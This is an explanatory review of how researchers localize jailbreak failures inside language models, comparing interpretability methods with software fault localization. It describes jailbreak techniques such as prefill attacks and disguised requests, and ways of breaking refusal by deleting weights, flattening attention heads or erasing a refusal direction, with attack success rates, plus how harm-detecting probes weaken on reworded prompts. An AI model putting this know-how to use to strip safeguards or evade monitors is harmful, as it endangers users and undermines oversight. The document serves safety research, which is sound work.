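# How reliably safety failures can be located inside a neural network

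## What it means to locate a safety failure

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and other harms. The trained models decline most such requests when they are stated plainly, but comply with some that are disguised. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, try to trace these failures to particular parts of the network, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or even a single weight. They call this localization, and they often propose a repair at the place they found.

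*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes the usual method in four steps. A researcher picks a candidate location using a heuristic, records what the network computes there on a set of inputs, changes those values, and concludes that the location is responsible for the model's behaviour if that behaviour changes as expected. Every step requires access to the network's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models, typically with about 2 to 14 billion parameters.

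### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). The attention block contains heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block processes each token separately. Its units are neurons, each with one set of weights that determines which pattern activates it and another that determines what it contributes when active. Alpaca-7B, the small open model that Wang and Veitch studied, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads.

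Neither block overwrites a token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $l$ as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because that vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component (any part of the model that can be singled out) contributed to it. This makes localization look feasible, but a later component can cancel what an earlier one added or compensate for its absence.

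Weights are the numbers that training fixes, while activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and attack success rate

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests with some version of "I can't help with that". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in 13 open chat models that erasing one direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) from the residual stream stops refusals, and that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability.

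A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Different jailbreaks can affect the model's internals differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and one that tracks refusal. A role-play attack weakened the refusal direction and left the harmfulness direction active. An attack that rewrites the request in innocent-sounding terms did the reverse, and one that hides the request in computer code weakened both. So the location of a failure found with one attack may not be the right location for another.

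Studies measure safety failures with the attack success rate (ASR), the number of attacks judged successful divided by the number tried. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate depends on the choice of harmful prompts, on the judge, and on whether the attacker gets one try or the best of many, so rates from different studies often can't be compared. Early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. Most now use a trained classifier or another language model as the judge, but these also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six popular judges on replies that people had already labelled. On a hard set of 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, about a third of the attacks that one judge counted as successful had actually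 failed, an error that inflates the ASR.

The attack success rate (ASR) also needs a baseline, since models answer some harmful requests without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 plain harmful prompts, then on the same prompts disguised with known attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the rate without an attack was already more than half the rate with one. An edit that breaks the model also lowers its ASR, so a low rate after a repair means little without a check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

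### Ways of finding a location

Ablation is the simplest method. The researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the model's behavior changes. This destroys all the information the component carried, relevant or not. It can also understate the component's role, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, a tendency known as self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which self-repair hid about 70% of a component's effect.

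Activation patching swaps an activation for another instead of deleting it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris", that component carries some of the difference between the two prompts. For a jailbreak, the pair might be a harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. A common score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

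$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually report such scores as single numbers with no margin of error.

Patching can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests whether the behaviour needs a component. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to explain why neither result implies the other. If the output requires both components A and B, breaking either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not restore it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one restores the output, but breaking only one leaves it intact.

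Causal tracing is the form of patching that Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find where a model holds a fact. It needs only one prompt, because random noise supplies the corruption. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the procedure for a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and true answer $o$. Add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, run the model up to layer $\ell$, overwrite the state at token $t$ with the clean state $v_{(t,\ell)}$, and let the remaining layers run as normal. Then

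$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

In one example from the study, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923, and adding noise lowers this to 0.001. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.5, its tracing effect would be 0.499. Dividing the effect by the full drop, $p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$, gives the fraction recovered, where 1 means complete recovery. In practice, researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers, five by default in this study, so a high score at one layer partly reflects the layers around it.

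Patching takes a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. The estimate for a component with activation $a$ and output score $F$ is

$$\Delta F \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. The estimate assumes that the network's output changes linearly near its current state. It can be wrong when the actual change is large, so careful studies confirm the top candidates by actually patching them.

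A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from a component's activations without intervening on the network. Wang and Veitch trained one on each of Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads to tell truthful answers from false ones, and took the 16 most accurate heads as the location of truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues warn that "Decodability is not causality". A probe can detect information in a component even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

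Weight-importance scores rank a model's individual weights. Some use only a weight's size, on the assumption that larger weights have more effect. Others multiply the weight by the gradient of the model's output or training loss, which roughly estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Researchers who compute these scores on harmful requests and refusals sometimes call the top-ranked weights a safety region, meaning a set of parameters said to produce the safety behaviour. A high score is only a prediction of what removing the weight would do.

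### Kinds of edit

An edit is a deliberate change to weights or activations, meant to alter one behaviour and leave others unchanged. The edit site is the component or components the edit changes.

A rank-one weight edit adds the outer product of two vectors to one of the model's weight matrices: $W' = W + b a^{\top}$. For an input activation $h$, this shifts the matrix's output by $(a \cdot h)\,b$, so the edit does almost nothing unless $h$ resembles $a$. ROME, a well-known method for rewriting facts, makes this kind of edit in a single MLP block, by default at layer 6 of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

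Fine-tuning confined to chosen layers is ordinary further training with most of the network frozen. The trainable part is often LoRA, a set of small low-rank matrices added to selected weights. A looser variant restricts the training objective to particular layers, but not the trainable weights. For example, Chua and colleagues' repair, HARC, trains LoRA matrices so that activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions rise together at a few layers where they normally diverge. HARC reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67.

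The remaining two kinds can work while the model runs, without changing its weights. Steering adds a vector to activations in the residual stream or a head's output to push the model towards some behaviour. The vector is typically the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average on counterexamples, and a multiplier sets the strength. Removing a component means zeroing it or scaling it down, which is the same operation as ablation but left in place as a fix.

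### Four claims in one sentence

"The failure is located here" can mean any of four things:

1. A probe can read the relevant information here.
2. Removing this part changes the behaviour.
3. Restoring this part brings the behaviour back.
4. This is the best place to edit.

A prefill attack is a very simple jailbreak in which the attacker forces the model's reply to begin with "Sure, here is" and lets the model continue. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied this attack in several small open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

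A probe at the end of the user's prompt detects harm very well. It gave the requests that the models went on to answer average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as the scores for requests they refused. This result is partly guaranteed, because the forced words come after the prompt and cannot change what the network has already computed. But it rules out the explanation that the models comply because they fail to detect the harm.

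Removal experiments suggest a different location. When Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the forced words, refusals rose by 21 percentage points. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. But the same block also cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25% in a base model with no safety training, so the part that matters here seems to be the general mechanism for continuing a text, which nobody would want to remove from a working model.

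Restoration experiments give a third answer. Adding the harm direction back during the reply brought refusals back to 48%, against 14% for a random direction of equal size. Nearly all of the effect came from the first half of the reply. Adding the direction at the prompt, where the probe detects harm so well, had no effect, and Kwon calls the direction "a read-out, not a write-handle". Transplanting the model's own internal state from a refusal brought refusals to 74%. Replacing the entire state at the start of the reply restored refusal every time, but so did a replacement taken from harmless prompts, so this result doesn't help locate the failure.

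To find out where a lasting repair should go, a developer would still have to make comparable edits at many sites, tune each one properly, and compare how well each repairs the failure and what else it damages. One successful edit is weak evidence that its site is the best one. Wang and Veitch optimised an edit at 16 heads selected by probes, and it made Alpaca about as truthful as fine-tuning across all the heads did, but edits at 16 random heads often did just as well. Hase and colleagues likewise found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best for inserting a new fact. The central question is therefore whether reading, removal and restoration help predict the best edit site.

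Locating a failure correctly matters most for targeted repair. Zhang and colleagues warn that training only the wrong components may not fully fix the failure, may shift the behaviour into other components, or may leave brittle side effects. A developer might then put extra work into targeting the repair and get a worse result than ordinary fine-tuning would have given.

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can erode its refusals, and one proposed defence is to freeze the weights that refusal depends on. This works only if the list of those weights is nearly complete and training cannot erode refusals by changing the remaining weights. Showing that removing the listed weights breaks refusal does not establish either condition.

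Auditing sometimes requires less. A monitor that flags harmful requests needs only a place in the network where harm can be detected. Kwon's probe caught every attacked prompt and raised no false alarms on easy harmless ones, but its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on unsafe prompts with different wording. Certifying that a repair worked is harder, because the failure can persist by another route even after the suspected site changes.

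## How accurate fault localization is in ordinary software

Software engineers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1980s. When a program fails some of its tests, a fault localization tool ranks places in the code by how likely they are to contain the bug. Once a developer has fixed the bug, the fix shows which lines were wrong, and researchers can check how high the tool ranked them. This check is rarely possible for a neural network, but the results from software give a rough idea of how accurate localization is when the right answer is known.

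### How the tools rank lines of code

The most studied approach is spectrum-based fault localization, also called statistical debugging. The tool runs the program's tests and records which statements each test executes. (A statement is a single instruction, usually one line of code.) It gives high scores to statements that failing tests run often and passing tests run rarely. Researchers have proposed many formulas for the score. One of the best known is Ochiai:

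$$S(s) = \frac{\text{failed}(s)}{\sqrt{\text{total failed} \times (\text{failed}(s) + \text{passed}(s))}}$$

Here $\text{failed}(s)$ and $\text{passed}(s)$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run statement $s$. The score is 1 if every failing test runs the statement and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

Suppose an online shop's program gets the total wrong for some orders. The bug is in a line that applies discount codes, and it only matters for orders over $100. Two tests place large discounted orders, and both fail. Two more place small discounted orders, which run the faulty line but pass. A fifth test places a large order without a discount code. It also passes, and like the two failing tests it runs an innocent line that gives large orders free shipping. The scores are

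$$S(\text{faulty}) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times (2+2)}} \approx 0.71, \qquad S(\text{innocent}) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times (2+1)}} \approx 0.82$$

The non-faulty line ranks first. If the developers had written two more tests with large undiscounted orders, its score would drop to 0.63 and the faulty line would rank first. So the ranking depends on which tests the developers wrote, as well as on the program.

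Mutation-based ranking makes a small change to a statement in the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reruns the tests. It repeats this for every other change the tool supports. A statement ranks high if changing it affects the failing tests but not the passing ones. The tool MUSE counts an effect on a failing test only if the test then passes, while another tool, Metallaxis, counts any difference in the test's output.

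Program slicing works backwards from a wrong output to collect every statement that could have influenced it, either by computing a value that went into it or by deciding which branch ran. Dynamic slicing keeps only the statements that ran in the failing test. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a short function that should return the middle of three numbers. Given 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1. Several lines can set the return value, but only two of them ran, and tracing the value back leads straight to the faulty one.

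Spectrum-based ranking roughly resembles probing in interpretability, since it records an association without changing anything. Mutation-based ranking is closer to ablation and activation patching.

### Artificial bugs and real ones

To compare fault localization tools, researchers need many bugs with known locations. The easiest way to get them is with software that plants bugs by making small changes to working code. Most early comparisons used these bugs or ones that students and researchers had inserted by hand.

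Pearson, Campos and colleagues, in *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017), tested whether the results hold for bugs that programmers actually made. They reimplemented seven tools, five spectrum-based and two mutation-based, and ran them on 310 real bugs from open-source Java programs and 2,995 artificial ones. They planted the artificial bugs in statements that developers had changed to fix the real bugs, so both kinds were in the same parts of the code and the same tests had to expose them.

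Earlier papers had made ten claims that one of these tools was better than another. Seven held up on the artificial bugs, although most of the differences were very small. None held up on the real bugs, where four were reversed and the other six comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The smaller number of real bugs doesn't explain this, because the differences on artificial bugs were still significant when averaged down to 310 data points.

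Ranked by average score, Metallaxis, a mutation-based tool, came first of the seven tools on artificial bugs but sixth on real ones. This is partly because of how researchers make artificial bugs. If they plant a bug by changing a plus to a minus, one of the changes that a mutation-based tool tries will turn the minus back into a plus. Every failing test then passes, which reveals the bug's location. Hardly any real bugs can be fixed this way. In addition, about 10% of the real bugs involved statements that mutation-based tools couldn't alter, for example because deleting a return statement would stop the program from compiling. The tools put those statements at the bottom of their rankings.

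Spectrum-based tools don't have these problems, but artificial bugs were a poor guide to their accuracy too. For every tool, the correlation between accuracy on artificial bugs and accuracy on the matching real bugs was moderate at best, and mostly weak or negligible. Pearson and colleagues also found that the tools ranked differently on artificial bugs than on real ones, even when they looked only at real bugs that affected a single line, which should resemble artificial bugs most closely. Researchers sometimes test a localization method by planting a behaviour at a known place in a language model, and the method's accuracy on that behaviour may likewise be a poor guide to its accuracy on behaviours that weren't planted.

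### How often the bug is near the top of the list

A traditional measure of accuracy is the EXAM score, which is the bug's rank in the tool's list divided by the number of statements in the program. The best tools averaged about 0.04 on the real bugs, so a programmer reading down the list would reach the bug after about 4% of the statements. In a program with 100,000 statements, that would mean reading 4,000 of them. More recent studies usually count how often a faulty statement appears in the first one, five or ten places.

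Pearson and colleagues tested fault localization tools on 395 real bugs. The best spectrum-based tool, DStar, ranked a faulty statement in its top ten for 39% of them, as did Metallaxis, a mutation-based tool. A new hybrid that averages spectrum-based and mutation-based scores reached 45%. These rates count finding any one faulty statement as a success, but about three-quarters of real fixes change more than one. When the hybrid had to find all of them, its top-ten rate was 26%.

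In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018), Zou, Liang and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on 357 real bugs from five Java projects averaging 138,000 lines of code. The methods included slicing and stack traces, the lists of active function calls that a program prints when it crashes. They also trained a model to combine all the methods' scores into one ranking.

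| Study | Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues | DStar (spectrum-based) | – | 30% | 39% |
| Pearson and colleagues | Metallaxis (mutation-based) | – | 29% | 39% |
| Pearson and colleagues | Hybrid of both kinds | – | 36% | 45% |
| Zou and colleagues | Ochiai (spectrum-based) | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Zou and colleagues | Metallaxis (mutation-based) | 6% | 29% | 36% |
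| Zou and colleagues | Best form of slicing | 2% | 16% | 24% |
| Zou and colleagues | Stack trace | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Zou and colleagues | All methods combined | 20% | 47% | 57% |

The two studies drew on the same collection of bugs but treated tied scores differently, so their rates are not exactly comparable. Ties also partly explain why Ochiai's top-ranked statement was the faulty one for only 4% of bugs. Statements in an unbroken sequence always run together, so they get identical scores and the tool can't distinguish the faulty one from the others.

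Combining the methods helped a lot because they succeed on different bugs. The ranks that methods from different families gave to the same bug were almost uncorrelated. Stack traces were useless for most bugs but did best on the 90 that crashed the program, where they put a faulty statement first 22% of the time, twice as often as the next best method. However, a method designed for a certain kind of bug did not always work best on it. Predicate switching reverses the outcome of a program's yes-or-no conditions one at a time to see whether the failing test then passes. For bugs in such conditions, it put a faulty statement in the top ten 20% of the time, compared with 38% for Metallaxis.

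Soremekun and colleagues compared slicing with statistical debugging on 457 bugs in C programs. In programs with a single bug, slicing usually reached it sooner. Programmers would have to read 40 lines on average when following a slice, compared with 51 when using the best statistical formula. Statistical debugging more often found the bug within the first few lines, and it also did better in programs with several bugs. The best strategy was to check up to five of the top-ranked lines and then switch to slicing, which brought the average down to 30 lines. The programs were small, though. The 40 lines made up about 21% of the code, which suggests that a typical program had only around 200 lines to search.

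### What programmers do with a ranking

*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested whether a ranking helps programmers fix bugs. Thirty-four graduate students debugged two Java programs (a Tetris game and a library that reads XML files), using a spectrum-based tool on one or both. Overall, the tool made no significant difference to how long they took. It did help the strongest programmers with the easier bug, in Tetris, which they fixed in about 9 minutes with the tool and 14 and a half minutes without it.

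Parnin and Orso also tested, with ten of the students, whether the faulty line's rank mattered. Five used the original rankings, and five used altered ones that moved the Tetris bug down from 7th to 35th place and the XML bug up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, although with such small groups only a very large effect would have been detectable.

There are some possible reasons in the students' logs. Most of them jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug. Looking at the faulty line was also not enough to understand what was wrong with it. Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on it, only one stopped using the tool at that point, and the others carried on for another ten minutes on average.

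Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, responded with a larger study, in which 36 professional developers worked on 16 real bugs from four Java projects. The group given a list with the faulty line in the first five places took 11 minutes on average to fix a bug and succeeded 98% of the time. The group whose list had the faulty line in places six to ten took 16 minutes and succeeded 94% of the time, and the group with no list took 26 minutes and succeeded 77% of the time. Three-quarters of the developers with a list checked the first five lines in order, but only a third went on to the sixth. This may be why moving a bug from 83rd to 16th place did not help Parnin and Orso's students.

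However, Xia and colleagues made the lists in this study themselves instead of taking them from a real tool. They put the faulty line where they wanted it and filled the other places with random lines that the tests had run. The study therefore measures the value of a list that always has the bug in its top ten, whereas Ochiai placed 44% of real bugs in its top ten. It doesn't measure how much time developers lose when the list leaves the bug out. Random lines are probably also easier to dismiss than a real tool's plausible wrong answers.

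In *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (2017), Ang, Perez and colleagues started from 104 papers that cited Parnin and Orso. They found that researchers had adopted more realistic measures of accuracy, such as top-ten rates, but had run very few user studies.

### Where the bug is and where the fix goes

Accuracy studies on real bugs mostly define the correct location as the code the developer changed. This definition is hard to apply to the roughly 30% of real fixes that only add code, because the original program contains no faulty line to find. In one of Pearson and colleagues' examples, Google's Closure compiler was missing a check for one type of expression. The developer added it after two similar checks, but it would have worked just as well before or between them. Pearson and colleagues went through all the bugs of this kind by hand and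 accepted any of the valid places as correct.

*Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) measured how much experts agree when they debug the same code. To create a benchmark called DbgBench, the researchers paid twelve people, eleven of them professional developers, to locate, explain and fix 27 real bugs in the Unix programs find and grep. For most of the bugs, more than 75% of the participants independently named the same location as important for explaining the bug, and on average ten of the twelve gave essentially the same explanation. However, a typical explanation involved three or four separate pieces of code, and participants agreed less on the second and third most popular locations.

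They agreed much less about how to fix the bugs. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the original developer's. To fix a crash caused by a missing value, for instance, one developer might supply the value and another might check for its absence.

In one of these bugs, a find command that should have listed files less than two days old listed files exactly two days old. A function reads the minus sign in "-2" and moves a pointer past it. When the program calls the function again, it starts after the sign, reads only "2", and treats it as "exactly two". The agreed explanation includes the line that moves the pointer, but DbgBench's four examples of correct fixes all change the code that calls the function instead, for instance by passing it a copy of the pointer or by moving the pointer back afterwards. A tool that pointed to the line would be right about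 the cause, but a repair program that could edit only that line might have trouble finding a good fix.

Passing the original test was weak evidence that a fix was correct. Of the 290 fixes participants submitted, 97% passed the test that had exposed the bug, but only 63% passed code review. Of the 108 incorrect fixes, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 repaired only some cases, and 19 hid the symptom without removing the cause. A lower attack success rate after an edit to a language model does not rule out similar problems.

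Parnin and Orso saw something similar with Tetris. The bug was a wrong setting for how many ways a square block can turn. Several students, all working without the tool, left the setting wrong and changed the code that rotates blocks to correct how squares behaved. This is some evidence, from one bug, that localization can steer people towards the cause of a failure even if it doesn't save them time.

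### Bugs in programs that train neural networks

Some fault localization tools are made for deep-learning programs, the code that defines and trains a neural network. They are designed to find faults such as a wrong learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), a wrong loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or the wrong number of passes through the data. Some tools monitor training for warning signs, while others check the code against a list of rules.

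*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these tools on 22 faulty programs, 13 with planted faults and nine with real ones from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The nine were all that remained of an earlier collection of 58 after members of the same team checked which faults and fixes they could reproduce. The study measured recall, the share of the true faults that a tool reported, and precision, the share of its reports that were true. When the tools' reports were compared with the known fixes, the best average recall was 0.31 and the best precision was 0.23.

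Even these figures somewhat overstate the tools' accuracy. DeepFD, the tool with the highest recall, can report that an activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) is wrong, but not which layer it is in. Leaving out the two cases where this matters lowers its recall to 0.21. Another tool, UMLAUT, recommended the softmax activation function for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, but in 73% of those the last layer already used it. Humbatova and colleagues excluded this misleading advice from the scores.

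They suspected that the tools were sometimes right even when they disagreed with the known fix, so they searched for other fixes with a method called neutrality analysis. It starts from the faulty program and changes one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of neurons in a layer. It trains each new version ten times and averages the results. The search then makes further changes to the best five versions among those that do at least as well as the one they came from, and it runs for up to 48 hours in total. Any version that matches or beats the known fix counts as an alternative repair.

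The known fix for one real faulty program changed the activation functions, the loss function and the learning rate, and the search found 13 alternative fixes. When alternative fixes were also counted as correct, DeepFD's average recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61, and its precision was 0.41. Some of that increase must come from luck, since a tool is more likely to hit one of many acceptable answers than a single one. But the original scoring was also unfair to the tools, because it counted valid repairs as mistakes.

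A follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), reports how common alternatives to the known fix were. The search found an average of 69 per planted fault and 28 per real fault, although it found none for four of the 22 faults. The alternatives for real faults differed from the known fix in about six settings on average, compared with two for planted faults.

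The follow-up also tested GPT-4, which reached an average recall of 0.91. GPT-4 gave five to ten suggestions for each program, and recall doesn't penalize wrong suggestions, so its long lists may explain part of its lead. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. Kim and colleagues note that language models have consistently outperformed traditional methods on ordinary software. The tools in the table above don't use language models, so their rates probably understate what a developer can now expect.

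Two of their findings suggest that knowing a fault's location sometimes adds little to repair. Random search, which tries settings without attempting to locate the fault, often did better than AutoTrainer, a repair tool that diagnoses a training problem and applies a fix for it. In a preliminary trial, telling GPT which part of the code contained the faulty settings left its repairs largely unchanged. This is likely because when dozens of combinations of settings work, a repair tool can find one without identifying which setting the programmer got wrong.

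All of these tools look for mistakes in the training code and its settings. Fixing those mistakes involves retraining the network, which changes its weights throughout. Even if a tool correctly identifies the learning rate as the fault, it doesn't show which learned weights cause the network's errors. Researchers want to know this when they trace a jailbreak to a set of neurons.

### How far the comparison with language models is fair

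In both software and neural networks, researchers rank parts of a system by how strongly they correlate with a failure or by the effect of changing them. Both kinds of ranking depend on the inputs. A ranking of attention heads could change with a different set of jailbreaks, just as a ranking of lines of code can change with more tests. The best place to fix a failure can also differ from its cause, for reasons that aren't specific to software.

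The first of three important differences is that a program consists of discrete statements, and each test runs some of them and skips others. Spectrum-based ranking relies entirely on this. In a standard transformer, every attention head and MLP block computes something for every prompt, so researchers have to compare degrees of activity or measure the effect of an intervention. They do have the advantage that attribution patching can estimate the effects of thousands of changes at once, while a mutation-based tool has to rerun the tests for each change. Pearson and colleagues needed more than 100,000 hours of processor time for their mutation-based scores.

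A well-written software test also has a clear outcome, pass or fail, and gives the same result when repeated. Whether a jailbreak succeeded is often a matter of judgement, and automated judges get many cases wrong. A model may also refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Wrong or inconsistent results would make any ranking less reliable, because each score depends on separating failures from successes.

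The most serious difference is that researchers can score software tools against a known fix, even though it is only one of several that would have worked. Nobody has a corrected copy of a language model that shows which weights were wrong. The nearest substitute is an edit that works, but Wang and Veitch's results with random attention heads show that such an edit can reveal very little about where the failure is. There may also be no faulty component to find. A model that answers a disguised request may never have learned to refuse requests in that form, which would make the failure more like the missing check in the Closure compiler than like a faulty line.

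## Which components have been blamed for jailbreaks

Researchers can find out which parts of a language model its refusals depend on by switching a part off and checking whether the model still refuses. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this with individual weights and found that deleting less than 3% of them made a Llama-2 chat model answer nearly every harmful request. They suggested that safety training may be easy to defeat because it depends on so little of the network. Later studies tried to locate the responsible parts more precisely, in neurons, layers and even single attention heads.

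Most of this work locates the components that produce refusal and assumes that jailbreaks work by disrupting those same components. Two 2026 studies instead compare a request the model refuses with a jailbroken version it answers.

### Scoring individual weights

Wei and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. They collected the 7B model's own refusals of 420 harmful instructions and used a sample of 128 request-and-refusal pairs to score every weight (confusingly, they call single weights "neurons"). One of their two scores is SNIP, which comes from research on shrinking networks:

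$$I_{ij} = \text{average over examples of } \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{request})$$

The loss $L$ is higher the less likely the model finds the refusal. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.02, because setting it to zero would change the loss by roughly that much. The score ignores the direction of the change, so a weight whose removal would make refusal more likely can also rank high. The other score, Wanda, needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of the activations that pass through it while the model writes a refusal:

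$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the model from refusing because those weights were needed for almost everything the model did. Its average accuracy on six standard reasoning and question-answering tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly the level of guessing.

Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights a second time on ordinary instructions and answers. In each row of each weight matrix, they selected the $q$% of weights that scored highest for refusals, then excluded any that were also in the top $p$% for ordinary answers. They tried many values of $p$ and $q$. Deleting the best of these sets, each under 3% of the weights, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

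A parallel experiment suggests that general damage isn't the main explanation, though a fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 is not trivial when guessing scores about 0.37. Wei and colleagues split each weight matrix into simpler matrices (called ranks) and removed a few that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. In one case, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the attack success rate on plain harmful requests reached 71%.

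They also used probes to choose what to remove. Probes on over half of the model's 1,024 attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. Removing the heads with the most accurate probes broke refusal less than removing the selected weights did, among models that kept the same general accuracy.

### From weights to heads, neurons and layers

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for the smallest set of attention heads they could alter to break refusal. To score a head on a single request, they flatten its attention so that it spreads evenly over all the earlier tokens, then measure how much this changes the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. The score, called Ships, is the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the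 original and new probabilities. They blame the head with the highest score.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, flattening just that head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the average ASR from 4% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues chose the head separately for each request, so this result doesn't mean that one head controls all refusals. In Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on Llama 2, the ASR rose from 27% to 55%.

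A second method, Sahara, searches for heads that matter across many requests. It collects the model's final-layer activations for a set of harmful requests and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then measures how far flattening each head rotates those directions, keeps the head that rotates them most, and repeats the search for the next head to add. Flattening three heads found this way gave an attack success rate of 72% in Llama-2-7b-chat. Flattening more tended to lower the rate because the model began to produce nonsense, which counts as a failed attack.

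Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, studied units larger than a single weight but smaller than an attention head. They define a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix. For each harmful request, they scored every neuron by how much removing it changed the model's internal representation, and kept the top scorers in each matrix. They called a neuron a safety neuron if it was kept for every request. These neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters. A neuron could pass this test because it matters for all requests, not just harmful ones.

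*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead blames a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the network. The method compares the model's hidden states for harmful and ordinary prompts at each layer, using cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way), and selects the layers where the two kinds of prompt begin to separate as candidates. It then sets the boundaries by scaling the candidate layers' weights up or down and measuring how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to reproduce these results on four models and could not identify safety layers in any of them.

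The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found offers another way to score heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, took each head's output $O_h$ at the last token of a harmful request and measured how much of it lies along the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

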